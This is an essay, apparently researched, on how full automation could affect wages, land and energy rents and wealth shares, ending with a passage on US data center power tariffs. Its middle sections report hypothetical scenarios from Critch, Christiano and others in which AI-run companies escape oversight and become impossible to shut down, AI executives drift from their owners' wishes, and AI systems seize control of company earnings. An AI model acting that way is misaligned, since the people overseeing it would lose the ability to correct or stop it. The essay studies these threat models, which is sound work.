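US farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*) and only about 3 million by 1960. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1966 that technology might replace human workers as it had replaced these animals, but this has not happened in the 60 years since.

A long record of rising wages is only limited evidence about what would happen after AGI, because horses also survived earlier waves of automation. After a railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, the number of daily coaches between the cities fell from 29 to one within three years. But trains also created work for horses, which carried goods and passengers to and from the stations. The number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Their numbers collapsed only when engines could replace them in nearly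 every job.

The history of horses gives less support to the idea that machines make food too expensive for those they replace. Tractors ran on fuel made from oil, so they didn't compete with horses for feed. As farmers replaced their horses, they needed less feed, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that the cropland used to feed horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed land to grow more for people.

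Farmers replaced horses even though feed became cheaper, because the value of a horse's work fell below the total cost of keeping it, including stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time. Olmstead and Rhode cite an estimate that in 1944 tractors saved farmers 760 million hours of animal care. Similarly, cheap food would not guarantee people a living wage if housing or other necessities stayed expensive.

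AI could be worse for people than the tractor was for horses if it needed the same land and energy that people need. Corn ethanol is a closer parallel because it used land that could grow food, but it raised food prices without lowering anyone's wage through automation. No historical case involves a machine that can replace nearly all human work and also competes with people for necessities.

The analogy with horses is also too pessimistic. *What about the horses* points out that people, unlike horses, can use new technology to become more productive. That helps only if people can get the technology. Trammell describes an economy where investors earn more from fully automated factories than from equipment for human workers. Capital then moves to the factories, and wages can fall toward zero even if no natural resource is fixed.

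In a model from the comments on *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, wages hold steady under typical values if technology that helps people work improves a third as fast as technology for full automation. If automation improved by 10 percent a year and human-assisting technology by only 1.5 percent, wages would halve about every 25 years.

People also want some things because a person provides them, whereas horses kept only a few jobs of that kind, such as racing and pony rides. Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) argues that money saved through automation will go to services such as elder care, therapy and live performance. Most US consumer spending went to physical goods in 1929, but about two thirds now goes to services, where workers receive a larger share of the income.

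By the article's calculation, even if AI took over 85 percent of the economy, workers would receive at least 4.5 percent of all income if 30 percent of the remaining spending went to human labor. If workers now receive about 60 percent, their total pay would not fall if the economy grew at least 13-fold.

That would let people keep buying most goods, but not necessarily land and energy. If rent on land and energy were 10 percent of income, total wages would cover less than half of it, compared with six times that rent when workers receive 60 percent of income. *Economic Forces* acknowledges that Trammell also doubts the preference for human work will last, because AI will keep offering new products that compete for the same money.

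### Wages are not the only income

People would not necessarily starve if their wages fell below subsistence. Barnett expects that they could live on investments, public support or charity, and is broadly optimistic about human welfare. Similarly, some farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, even though the horses no longer did enough work to cover their upkeep.

If c is 0.1 and labor and capital grow 1,000-fold, the economy's output grows about 500-fold. Then 0.2 percent of output would equal everything the economy produced at the start. But that amount would rent only 2 percent of the land and energy, because rents would also have risen about 500-fold. People who already owned the land they needed would not have to pay those rents.

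## Who owns scarce resources and who can afford them

Rising rents hurt tenants and enrich landowners. In the town with 100 units of power and no way to add more, the data center pushed the price from 10 to 30. Households then paid 1,800 for 60 units, while the power plants' owners took in 3,000 instead of 1,000. If the households had owned the plants, they would have paid themselves for their own power and earned 1,200 by selling the other 40 units, and they could also have decided to sell less.

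The plants cost no more to run at the higher price, so the additional 2,000 is scarcity rent, meaning income beyond the cost of supply. In a power market, investors who see such rent can build more plants, and the added supply can lower the price until the rent disappears. Nobody can make more land, so a landowner can collect scarcity rent for as long as others want the land.

### Whether cheap goods make land more expensive

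If AI makes most goods cheap, people might spend what they save on things that stay scarce and bid up their prices. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that this happens only under a certain condition.

Song's model economy has an automated good, a fixed resource such as land, and a basic input. People can use the basic input directly or have machines turn it into the automated good. Energy could be such an input, because a household can heat its home with it or buy things made with it. As technology improves, each unit of the automated good takes less of the input to make.

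- M is the total amount of the basic input. Its price is 1, so all other prices are in units of it.
- X is the number of automated goods, and q is the price of each, which equals the amount of basic input needed to make one.
- S is the total amount of the fixed resource, and p is its price.
- b and g measure how much people value the fixed resource and the basic input.

Song assumes that people split their spending between the resource and direct use of the basic input in the ratio b to g. Automated goods take up qX units of the input, which leaves M − qX for direct use:

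spending on the resource = (b/g) × direct use of the basic input

pS = (b/g)(M − qX)

Since S, M, b and g stay the same, the resource gets more expensive only if qX, the total spending on automated goods, falls. Suppose the price of an automated good drops by 90 percent. If people then buy five times as many, they spend half as much as before, and the price of land rises. If they buy ten times as many, their spending and the price of land stay the same. If they buy 20 times as many, they spend twice as much, and land gets cheaper.

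### When rents rise, stay level or fall

How much more people buy depends on how soon they have enough. Song measures this by curvature, the percentage by which the value of one more unit falls when a person has 1 percent more. Song's simulation gives each person 10 units of the basic input and one unit of land, sets b equal to g, and raises productivity 100,000-fold. The table's price changes are Song's results, and the other figures follow from the same equations.

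| Curvature | Spending on automated goods per person | Price of land | Change in the price of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | rises from 6.23 to 9.95 | falls from 3.77 to 0.05 | −3.716 |
| 1 | stays at 6.67 | stays at 3.33 | 0 |
| 1.8 | falls from 7.22 to 0.09 | rises from 2.78 to 9.91 | +7.131 |

The same technology and the same amount of land produce opposite results, so AI doesn't necessarily make scarce resources more expensive. Song did not estimate curvature from real purchases, so the model doesn't show which row describes the future. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave food as an example of a good that people soon have enough of, and software as one they keep wanting more of.

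Data centers' electricity use has so far grown by about 15 percent a year even though chips have become more efficient, so more of the basic input is going into automated goods. If this continued, Song's model would predict falling land rents, but not that people would live comfortably. With a curvature of 0.6, machines end up with 99.5 percent of the basic input, so if that input is energy, people use almost none of it directly. People in the model choose this because they prefer the automated goods, but real households still need heat.

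Cheaper land would also not help everyone. In the same simulation, the price of land falls to about 1/75 of its starting level, but the price of automated goods falls to 1/100,000. Someone who makes the same goods by hand for a living would have to sell about 1,300 times as many to rent the same plot. Song's model leaves out such workers because everyone in it owns some of the basic input.

A fixed resource can also become cheap because technology lets each unit produce more. Song simulates a fixed stock of computers that must produce a fixed amount of output. As technology improves, their owners' rent falls from 64 to almost nothing. If the computers instead face a hard limit on output, rent rises from 446 to 607. A data center that can't get a larger grid connection may face a similar limit, although more efficient chips would let it do more with the connection it has.

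### How owning land protects people's access to it

A landowner can afford to use more land when rents rise, because the rent is also income. Song shows that, if everyone values the resource and the basic input equally strongly, a group's share of the resource is a weighted average:

share used = (1 − d) × share of purchasing power + d × share owned

Purchasing power here means what people have left after buying automated goods, not counting income from the resource. The weight d = b/(b + g) is the share of their remaining budget that people spend on the resource.

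Suppose d is one half, and people hold 20 percent of the purchasing power and 80 percent of the land, while companies hold the rest. People then use 50 percent of the land. If purchasing power totals 100, all the land is also worth 100. People have 20 in purchasing power and 80 in land, for a total of 100. They spend half of that, or 50, on land, which is enough for half of all the land.

If people sell land until they own only 20 percent, the sale does no harm as long as they keep the money. Their share of purchasing power is then 80 percent, and they can still afford half of the land. If they spend the money on something that doesn't last, they can use only the 20 percent they still own, because they can't afford to rent the land they sold.

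Ownership matters less if the resource takes up only a small part of spending. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts natural resources at about 5 percent of world income. If d, the share of spending that goes to land, were also 5 percent, people with 20 percent of the purchasing power and 80 percent of the land would use 23 percent of the land. Selling most of their land would reduce the share they use by only three points. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources' share of income to rise toward 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world, though that may not happen for a long time. Owning land would offer more security as its share of income grew.

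The formula also shows that dividing land equally can make land use less equal. If one group has 20 percent of the purchasing power and 80 percent of the land, and another has the reverse, each uses half of the land. After an equal division, the groups would use 35 and 65 percent. In most countries, however, the people with the most money also tend to own the most land, and Song finds that equal division reduces inequality in that case.

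### When companies buy land to expand

The buyers in Song's model are consumers, who want land to live on or enjoy. A company that buys land for solar farms or factories may always want more, so applying the model to companies goes beyond what Song proves. One way to apply it is to assume that companies spend a larger share of their wealth on land than people do. In the table, people hold 20 percent of the purchasing power and always spend half of their wealth on land.

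| Share of land that people own | Share they use if companies spend 50% of their wealth on land | Share they use if companies spend 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 45% |
| 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 0% | 10% | 1.2% |

Companies that want a lot of land do little harm to people who own most of it, because the companies' bids raise the land's value. People without land lose almost all access to it, even though their purchasing power hasn't changed. Whether people own land can therefore matter more than how much companies want it.

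The model leaves out people's need for a minimum amount of food and space, so those whose share drops to 1.2 percent use less land but never starve. Song also notes that higher rents could lead to more construction, which would make the resource less fixed, and that a company with little competition could keep the price of automated goods well above their cost.

### How reinvestment shrinks the human share of wealth

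The access formula takes purchasing power as given, but people's share of it can fall year after year without anyone taking anything from them. Suppose people own 90 percent of all wealth, and a group of companies that reinvest everything owns the rest. Both earn 10 percent a year on their wealth. People spend most of their income, so their wealth grows by only 2 percent a year, while the companies' wealth grows by the full 10 percent.

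| Year | People's wealth | Companies' wealth | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 30 | 163 | 174 | 48% |
| 60 | 295 | 3,045 | 9% |
| 90 | 535 | 53,130 | 1% |

After 90 years, people are six times as rich as at the start, but total wealth has grown more than 500-fold. If the price of land kept pace with total wealth, people could buy only about a ninetieth as much land with their wealth as at the start. They could still afford many more automated goods. The loss would fall on those who had to buy or rent land.

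Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World...* describes an argument that wealth shares would freeze after full automation because AI advisers would earn everyone the same return. This holds only if everyone also saves the same proportion of their income. If some owners reinvest everything, others could keep their share by doing the same, but they would never get to spend the money.

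Trammell and Patel argue that small differences in saving will matter much more than in the past. As long as production needs workers, a company that buys ever more machines runs short of people to operate them. The return on machines then falls and wages rise, which limits inequality. With full automation, additional machines stay useful, so this limit disappears. Almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the start and saved the most, or to their heirs.

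The rich may also earn higher returns, because small investors can't buy shares in many of the fastest-growing private companies. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. If one investor earns 12 percent a year, another earns 10, and both reinvest everything, the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's doubles about every 38 years.

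Some owners already prefer growth to spending. Patel notes that Mark Zuckerberg could pay out Meta's profits as dividends but prefers that it build more data centers. In the same interview, Trammell adds that a person who always wants more capital will save more than others and own most of the wealth in the long run. But owners die, heirs spend, and governments raise taxes, so a decade of this behavior is weak evidence about the next 90 years.

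As long as people own the companies, the table shows a growing gap between people who spend and people who reinvest. Humanity as a whole loses its share only if the reinvested wealth stops belonging to people. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe two ways this might happen. Companies under competitive pressure might let AI systems decide how to use company earnings, or AI systems might take that control by force. People and AI systems would then both accumulate machines, and the human share of capital would approach zero even if the AI systems respected human property. Growiec and colleagues leave land and energy out of their equations but warn that a human economy and an AI economy on the same planet might come into conflict over both.

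Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects the original owners of capital to lose new wealth to others, as Europe's landed aristocracy did during the Industrial Revolution. Landowners held most of the capital at the start, but the fastest growth was in factories and railways, where newcomers could start small and build fortunes. Beren argues that losing even 1 percent to newcomers in each round of growth would shrink the owners' share geometrically.

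The original owners' final share of wealth depends heavily on how much of the gains on their capital they lose. Suppose the economy doubles ten times. If they lose 1 percent of the gains in each doubling, they end up with 95 percent of all wealth. If they lose half, which Beren thinks is closer to the truth, they end up with about 6 percent, but they are still almost 60 times as rich as before because the economy has grown about 1,000-fold. Beren likewise expects most people to live in abundance while their share shrinks.

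The comparison with the aristocracy may not fit landowners in a fully automated economy as well. Land became less important to the economy because factories needed much less of it than farms to produce the same value. An industry that covered large areas with solar panels would make land more important, and people who held on to their land might keep up better than the aristocrats did.

### People who start with nothing

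Owning land or shares can't protect people who have neither. Trammell and Patel report that about 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent held no stocks in 2022. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything:

| What the coefficient measures | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
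| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Highest national income inequality on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of publicly traded stock | well over 0.9 |

If wages stopped mattering, income would depend on what people owned. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presents a model in which households' control over AI workers depends on their wealth when the technology arrives. People without savings at that point would miss their only chance to get a share. The model assumes this rule rather than deriving it from how companies sell AI services today.

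Many people's only major asset is their home. Real estate makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel consider ordinary houses a poor investment for an automated economy, because most of their value comes from the building or from being near other people. The price of the median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. This low land price suggests that investors don't expect a severe land shortage soon. A house may do badly as an investment, but the owner can still live in it without paying rent.

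People without property would have to live on wages, gifts or public support. Even if most wages fell, some people could still sell what Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* calls "human-intrinsic" goods, which customers want from a person. This income would count as purchasing power in the access formula. But in the example where companies spend 90 percent of their wealth on land, people with 20 percent of the purchasing power and no property could use only 1.2 percent of the land.

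Whole countries could be in a similar position. For decades, poor countries have grown faster than rich ones by combining imported machines with plentiful labor. Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or stop if machines no longer need workers. Selling natural resources would help only some countries, and foreigners own much of what is in the ground, including about half in South Africa.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country such as the United Kingdom that pays foreign companies for AI. If those payments stay at about an eighth of the country's output, foreigners eventually own around 70 percent of its capital. If the payments rise to a quarter or more, they eventually own almost all of it. Wossnig says these figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model covers machines and companies but not land.

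Governments could give property to people who have none. Under a proposal called universal basic capital, everyone would receive shares in companies and live on the income. Growiec and colleagues write that people must not be able to sell these shares, because inequality would otherwise return. A person who sold their shares and spent the proceeds would lose that income, and without wages would find it almost impossible to save up again.

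Trammell and Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) compares this restriction to giving people food stamps instead of money. It protects people who would save too little, but it also limits their freedom to spend. Trammell and Ho add that widespread ownership could protect everyone by making it harder for a few rich people to dominate politics.

### Whether people could keep what they own

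Landowners could lose their land even if they never want to sell it. Suppose a plot is worth $10,000 and the owner pays a property tax of 1 percent, or $100 a year. If industrial demand raised the plot's value 100-fold, the tax would be $10,000 a year. An owner whose other income had not grown would have to rent out part of the land, borrow against it or sell. A government could prevent this by taxing homes less than industrial land.

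Ownership also depends on someone enforcing it. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* notes that property is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company, and that governments have taken property from people many times. The essay criticizes economists who write about the world after AGI, including Trammell, for assuming that the basic structure of the economy will stay much the same. Most economic models, for example, assume that property rights will be enforced. This is a fair objection to the access formula, in which people who own 80 percent of the land collect 80 percent of the rent regardless of their political power.

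People who no longer work would not necessarily lose their property or public support. Trammell and Ho note that almost every developed country makes large transfers to groups whose labor earns little, including elderly, disabled and destitute people. They argue that rich people might keep paying taxes for these transfers because each knows that a legal system funded by the others would punish anyone who stopped. But the people who pay for today's transfers are mostly workers, many of whom have elderly parents or expect to grow old themselves, and companies run by AI systems would have neither of these reasons to support people.

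## Automated industry that no longer needs human customers

A company that has replaced all its workers with machines still has to sell what it makes, so if its buyers are people, it has a reason to keep supplying them. Industry can keep growing while people go without only if it does not need human customers either. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a hypothetical scenario in which this happens through a network of automated companies that Critch calls the production web.

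### From automated managers to ruined farmland

The story begins with software that analyzes a company's cash flow, work processes and messages, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it direct their staff. Soon it replaces managers, including some chief executives, in nearly every industry, and companies that keep people in charge fall behind.

The most automated companies negotiate faster and start to trade mainly with each other. They include materials suppliers, builders, utilities, and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything from raw materials and electricity. Together they can run and expand without buying anything from outside the group. One develops software that does engineering work, and within a few years machines replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

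People then lose oversight of the companies. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without usable records. The companies also sell people plenty of goods at very low prices. Antitrust law is mainly concerned with whether consumers are worse off, so nobody can make a good case against the companies in court. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content.

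By the time people agree that the companies are a threat, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are too widespread and well defended to shut down. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Running out of oxygen is the least plausible, because burning all known fossil fuel reserves would use only 0.3 percent of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

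In the fastest version of the story, which takes a little over a year, automated organizations build free solar-powered homes and robot-run farms, partly to win people over, and housing prices fall. People would not be able to tell from their low bills and cheap food what comes later. The organizations then build factories that each produce five more factories a day. Starting from one factory, if each covered a square kilometer and kept up that pace, they would cover all the land on Earth in less than two weeks. No mine or power supply could support that, so this version is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

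### Why it hardly matters which company goes first

Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. Software replaces engineers before managers in one version and after them in another. In a third, banks automate and keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence.

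Critch calls this kind of development a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because a friend who wanders off will catch up, and agent-agnostic because the group still arrives if different people lead at different times.

In the production web, a company that slows down to keep people in charge loses business to competitors that don't, so the economy as a whole continues to automate. Making one company's software safer, or closing that company, would therefore change little. Critch suggests weakening the competitive pressure itself, since it can be easier to change a whole group's plans than to persuade one member to drop out. He adds that processes driven by competition can also be good, and supports competition among private firms to develop better ways of regulating AI.

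One reviewer of the post objects that the stories assume companies always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel. For example, many US electric utilities, which the production web would need, are local monopolies, so they can keep human managers without losing customers to a rival. This makes a rapid takeover of the economy less likely, but it offers less protection over several decades, especially if automated companies can build their own power plants.

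### How two companies can live off each other

The production web resembles an older idea from Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which imagines an economy that drifts away from human control until it has no connection to what people want. In the simplest case, one company uses mining robots to produce steel, and another uses steel to build mining robots. They trade these products with each other, so both companies can grow even if nobody else wants steel or robots.

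Suppose a robot lasts a year, produces 12 tonnes of steel in that time, and takes 10 tonnes to replace. That leaves a surplus of 2 tonnes per robot, which the companies can distribute to their owners or use to build more robots. The table starts with 100 robots.

| Use of the surplus | Robots after 50 years | Steel paid out in the first year | Steel paid out in a year, after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
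| Owners take all of it | 100 | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Owners take half | 11,700 | 100 tonnes | 11,700 tonnes |
| All of it becomes robots | 910,000 | 0 | 0 |

The pair needs no human buyer in any of these cases, but it needs a physical surplus. If each robot produced only 9 tonnes, the number of robots would fall by 10 percent a year unless someone outside the pair kept paying for more. A real economy would also have to make chips, bearings, lubricants and thousands of other things without human help. Alexander admits he can't tell whether a whole economy could form such a loop.

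Trade between companies doesn't show whom an economy serves, because one company's spending is another's income. That depends on who controls the surplus and what they want. If the owners want houses, even a long chain of machines making machines will eventually produce houses. If the owner is an investor who always wants more capacity, or software trained to expand production, the steel goes into making more robots, which uses the most ore and energy and delivers nothing to anyone.

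Alexander gives a reason to expect that people will stay in control of the surplus. The first companies sold to people, and later companies supplied earlier ones, so each company ultimately serves a human buyer. Investment funds likewise trace back to human investors, though Alexander is less sure of this. A closed loop that serves no human buyer would have to form by accident, since few people would pay to create one.

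He mentions one such accident, in which two pricing programs reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million. This is weak evidence that mines and factories could fall into a similar loop, because the programs only had to raise a price, while mines and factories have to keep obtaining real materials.

Long supply chains could also drift away from what people want. Alexander imagines a hundred layers of companies, each serving its customer's purpose slightly imperfectly. If each layer kept 99 percent of that purpose, about 37 percent of the original would remain after a hundred layers, compared with about 90 percent if each layer kept 99.9 percent. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors, but real customers return faulty parts and change suppliers.

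### Would shareholders let it happen?

The most important criticism of Critch's story came from Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their users or owners want. In the comments on the post, he agreed that competition would push companies to automate, trade and invest. He argued that a company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would do the same, but the proceeds would still belong to the shareholders, who don't want to starve.

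Christiano argued that if food ran short, machines working for the shareholders would try as hard to secure food as to build factories, and that an aligned AI executive would warn the board where events were heading. The story therefore depends on AI systems failing to do what their owners want, and Christiano thought it contained too little explanation of how that would happen. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had already made a similar objection.

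Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his example, a company's board at first meets regularly with its AI executive to correct it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this to keep up with competitors. Every board wishes they would all slow down, but they fail to agree to do so, and antitrust law may make agreement harder.

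Christiano answered that this AI is misaligned. He wrote that alignment research tries to prevent exactly this behavior, in which an AI keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they want. The dispute was partly about words, and Critch was willing to call the companies misaligned. He said he should have more clearly described the failure to bargain. Later he wrote that the problem is a failure to cooperate on alignment, and Christiano replied that they broadly agreed.

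A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he called similar to Critch's in many ways. The story describes what might happen if alignment turns out to be hard.

### How much it costs to care about people

Critch and Christiano still disagreed about how quickly companies that ignore human values would overtake the rest. Critch thinks that organizations that aim only to acquire more resources tend to win. Christiano thinks their advantage is tiny, because owners who care about people can invest nearly as much and spend only a little on human needs.

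In Christiano's example, the average owner saves 99 percent of their income and another saves 95 percent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimates, the second owner's share of wealth has fallen by about half. The loss is even smaller if everyone earns the same return and wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate. The fraction of the starting share that remains is then

10,000^(s/0.99 − 1)

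where s is the second owner's savings rate.

| Income saved | Fraction of starting share left |
|---|---|
| 95% | 69% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.06% |

Christiano's argument works well for the very rich, who can live comfortably on 5 percent of their income. It works much less well for people with modest savings, who have to spend most of what they earn and would lose nearly all of their share. Christiano points out that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than this effect takes away, but taxes help only as long as governments keep collecting them.

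The output lost by sparing what people need also looks modest compared with fast growth. Arable land is about a tenth of the world's land area. If output were proportional to land, leaving all arable land to farmers would reduce an automated economy's output by about a tenth, which it would recover in less than a year at 15 percent growth. But a company would gain little by leaving its own fields alone if its competitors covered theirs with solar panels, so the companies would need an agreement, or a government that enforced one.

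Critch also argued that the parts of each society that focus on production might cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves do. Christiano asked for an example and wrote that an American manufacturer that shared its methods freely with Chinese rivals would lose business, so competition would select against such cooperation. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. That is possible, but ordinary profit-seeking companies would make the same deal, and their owners would benefit.

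Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that governments would step in. He noted that the United States, its main allies and China produced more than 40 percent of world output, regulated companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and had so far avoided nuclear war. If their AI advisers honestly warned them of the danger, a few governments could force everyone to slow down. Critch still saw at least a 10 percent chance that competition between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century. Shulman's argument is strong if the AI advisers are reliable and honest and citizens still have political influence, but it is less reassuring otherwise.

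### When obedient machines could still ruin the air

Another commenter pointed out that a higher share price doesn't always benefit shareholders, because a company can raise its profits by poisoning the air they breathe. In a hypothetical example, ten towns each own one company. Each company can save $10 million by polluting, which causes $20 million of harm spread evenly over all ten towns.

| Decision | Savings for a town's company | Harm to the town | Result for the town |
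|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own company pollutes | $10 million | $2 million | gains $8 million |
| All ten companies pollute | $10 million | $20 million | loses $10 million |

Each town is $8 million better off if its own company pollutes, whatever the other towns do. Ten perfectly obedient AI executives could therefore make everyone worse off. They might warn their owners, but a warning helps only if the towns can make and enforce an agreement.

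Christiano's objection is stronger against outbidding than against depletion. If a company buys farmland, its owners still control how the land is used, and aligned machines would follow their wishes. But companies that pollute air nobody owns can cause harm just by failing to cooperate. It would take a far worse failure to make human survival impossible, because owners who could see that they were about to die would have strong reason to bargain.

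### Three ways people could lose access to necessities

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar decline, but their argument does not depend on companies trying to maximize production. Companies adopt AI because it works without rest and is cheap to copy. Tax rules also favor it. Suppose hiring a worker costs an employer $100, of which $30 goes to taxes and insurance. The worker would do the job for $70 but loses it to an AI system that costs $90. People who expect this may stop training for the job, which leaves employers more dependent on AI.

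The most direct danger is competition for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues write that if AI systems use these resources more efficiently than people do, there will be economic pressure to divert them from human uses, though owners can refuse to sell.

Supply chains for human goods could also decay. A factory that makes a medicine might have fixed costs of $100 million a year. If 10 million patients can pay, each has to cover $10 of those costs, but if only 1 million can, each has to cover $100. More patients then stop buying it, and the factory may close. This is the reverse of the earlier electricity example, in which a new customer lowered everyone's rates by sharing fixed costs.

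Supply chains would not decay just because machines bought more. If machine demand grew 1,000-fold while 10 million patients could still pay, the factory supplying them would have as many customers as before. It would get into trouble only if the patients lost their income or other companies outbid it for materials, workers or energy. Supply chain decay would therefore mostly worsen the damage from falling incomes and scarce resources, rather than be a separate cause.

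People could also lose their influence over economic decisions. Financial markets might become too fast for them, and the economy too complex to understand or regulate. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this situation to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they can neither understand nor influence. The cattle are still fed, and people could likewise lose control without losing necessities at first. But they could no longer tell whether their supplies were secure, or do much about it if they weren't. Trustworthy AI advisers might help, so Christiano's point about alignment applies here too.

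### Building up industries that serve people

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch estimates an 85 percent chance that AI will have killed everyone by 2050. He attributes 35 percentage points to people losing control of one of the first AGI systems, and 50 to a gradual handover of the economy to machines that ends in human extinction through pollution, resource depletion or war. No model or data set supports these personal estimates, and Christiano and Shulman gave strong reasons to think the gradual path is less likely than Critch estimates.

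The essay partly answers Christiano. Critch expects 1 to 10 percent of people to accept a future in which machines replace humanity, an attitude he calls successionism. Even with no alignment failure, AI systems that faithfully served such people could build an economy without humans. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he believes that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, already think this way. His estimate does not come from a survey, and people who agree with the idea in conversation may not act on it. They would also have to acquire enormous wealth or power while everyone else failed to stop them.

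Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people rather than machines, such as health care, agriculture, education and entertainment. A hospital company earns money only if people are alive and can pay, so it has a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive and able to pay. Critch wants these industries to gain enough from AI over the next few years to keep pace with the machine economy. He co-founded a company that uses AI to collect patients' medical records, research their health questions and prepare them for doctor's appointments.

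Readers doubted that this would be enough. One asked how people could protect such industries once they had no economic, political or military power. Another argued that machines can expand so easily that anything made only for humans would soon be tiny in comparison. If industries that serve people start with 30 percent of the economy and grow by 3 percent a year while the rest grows by 15 percent, their share falls to about 1.5 percent after 30 years. The other industries could then outspend those serving people on lobbyists as well as on land and energy.

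Critch replied that people must keep some economic or political power to survive, almost by definition. That is true, but it does not explain how a shrinking industry would provide that power. A large health care industry would give many voters and companies a stake in human survival, but it would not by itself reserve any farmland or water.

Agriculture uses more of what people need, but it is less dependent on serving them than Critch's list suggests. Farmers profited from the US ethanol mandate while people around the world paid more for food, and farmers can sell their land to data center developers. Health care is harder to redirect, because machines don't need surgery or medicine.

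### Which stages have a counterpart in 2026

| Stage of the production web | Closest counterpart in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Automated management and engineering | Coding assistants; software that recommends products, trades securities and plans deliveries | Large companies without human managers |
| Trade among automated companies | Trading programs that buy from and sell to each other | Mines, factories and power plants that sustain each other without people |
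| Loss of oversight | Unreported gas turbines; poor records of water use | Companies that regulators and courts can't reach |
| Dependence | Everyday reliance on computing | Facilities that a government can't shut down |
| Production without human buyers | None | Companies whose earnings never reach people |
| Exhaustion of what people need | Local air pollution and strained water supplies | Worldwide loss of farmland, water or breathable air |

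The early stages are the furthest along. In the version of Critch's story that starts with engineers, the first step is software that writes programs from plain-language instructions, which companies now sell widely. Kulveit and colleagues note that automated systems also make some decisions in trading and logistics. But people adopted these tools to serve other people, and people still own the companies involved.

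Oversight has weak spots but has not broken down, and the companies involved do not resemble a network too well defended to stop. xAI had far more gas turbines in Mississippi than it had acknowledged, but regulators counted them and a federal judge let a lawsuit over them proceed. Local governments can still refuse data centers.

The argument depends most on the stage in which industry no longer needs human customers, and that stage has the least evidence. The data center boom still relies on people's spending, although it can look like industry building for its own sake because much of the money goes from one company to another. If people stopped paying for AI services, directly or through the companies they buy from, construction would slow.

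A clearer sign of the later stages would be a profitable company whose earnings no person could claim. In Alexander's sketch of how one might start, a programmer releases a ride-hailing app that collects fares in digital currency and uses some of the money to pay anyone who lends it computing power. The app would keep running even if a government arrested the programmer, but it would still depend on human passengers.

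## Rules that reserve resources for people

A company that no longer needed human customers would still have to obey the law as long as a government could enforce it. The government could make the company pay the costs it causes, require it to supply its own power or use less when power is short, limit how much of a resource it gets, or guarantee people a minimum amount. In the United States, the fight over such rules in 2026 was mostly about electricity.

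### Charging data centers for their own equipment

If a utility builds a power line for a data center that never opens, other customers may have to pay for the line. A large-load tariff, a set of rates and contract terms for the biggest customers, can prevent this. Ohio's regulator approved one for the utility AEP Ohio in 2025. It requires large new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A company that reserves 100 MW and uses 40 MW pays for 85 MW. Ohio also charges new data centers $10,000 to $100,000 to study their effect on the grid, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.

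After regulators approved the tariff, AEP Ohio reported that requests from data centers had fallen from about 30 GW to 13 GW. The tariff probably discouraged speculative projects. That could help keep bills down, because PJM's auctions have charged customers for data centers that don't exist yet, but the drop in requests isn't evidence that anyone's bill fell.

Howland (2026) reports in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that more states are adopting large-load tariffs. But the industry has fought obligations in Georgia and Ohio to cover its costs, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ratepayer Protections*.

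Households can pay more even under a strict tariff for power lines, because a data center also raises the wholesale price of power. Suppose a utility's existing customers use 1 billion kWh a year, and a new data center uses 200 million. The data center needs a power line that costs $6 million a year, and its demand raises the wholesale price from 4 to 5 cents per kWh.

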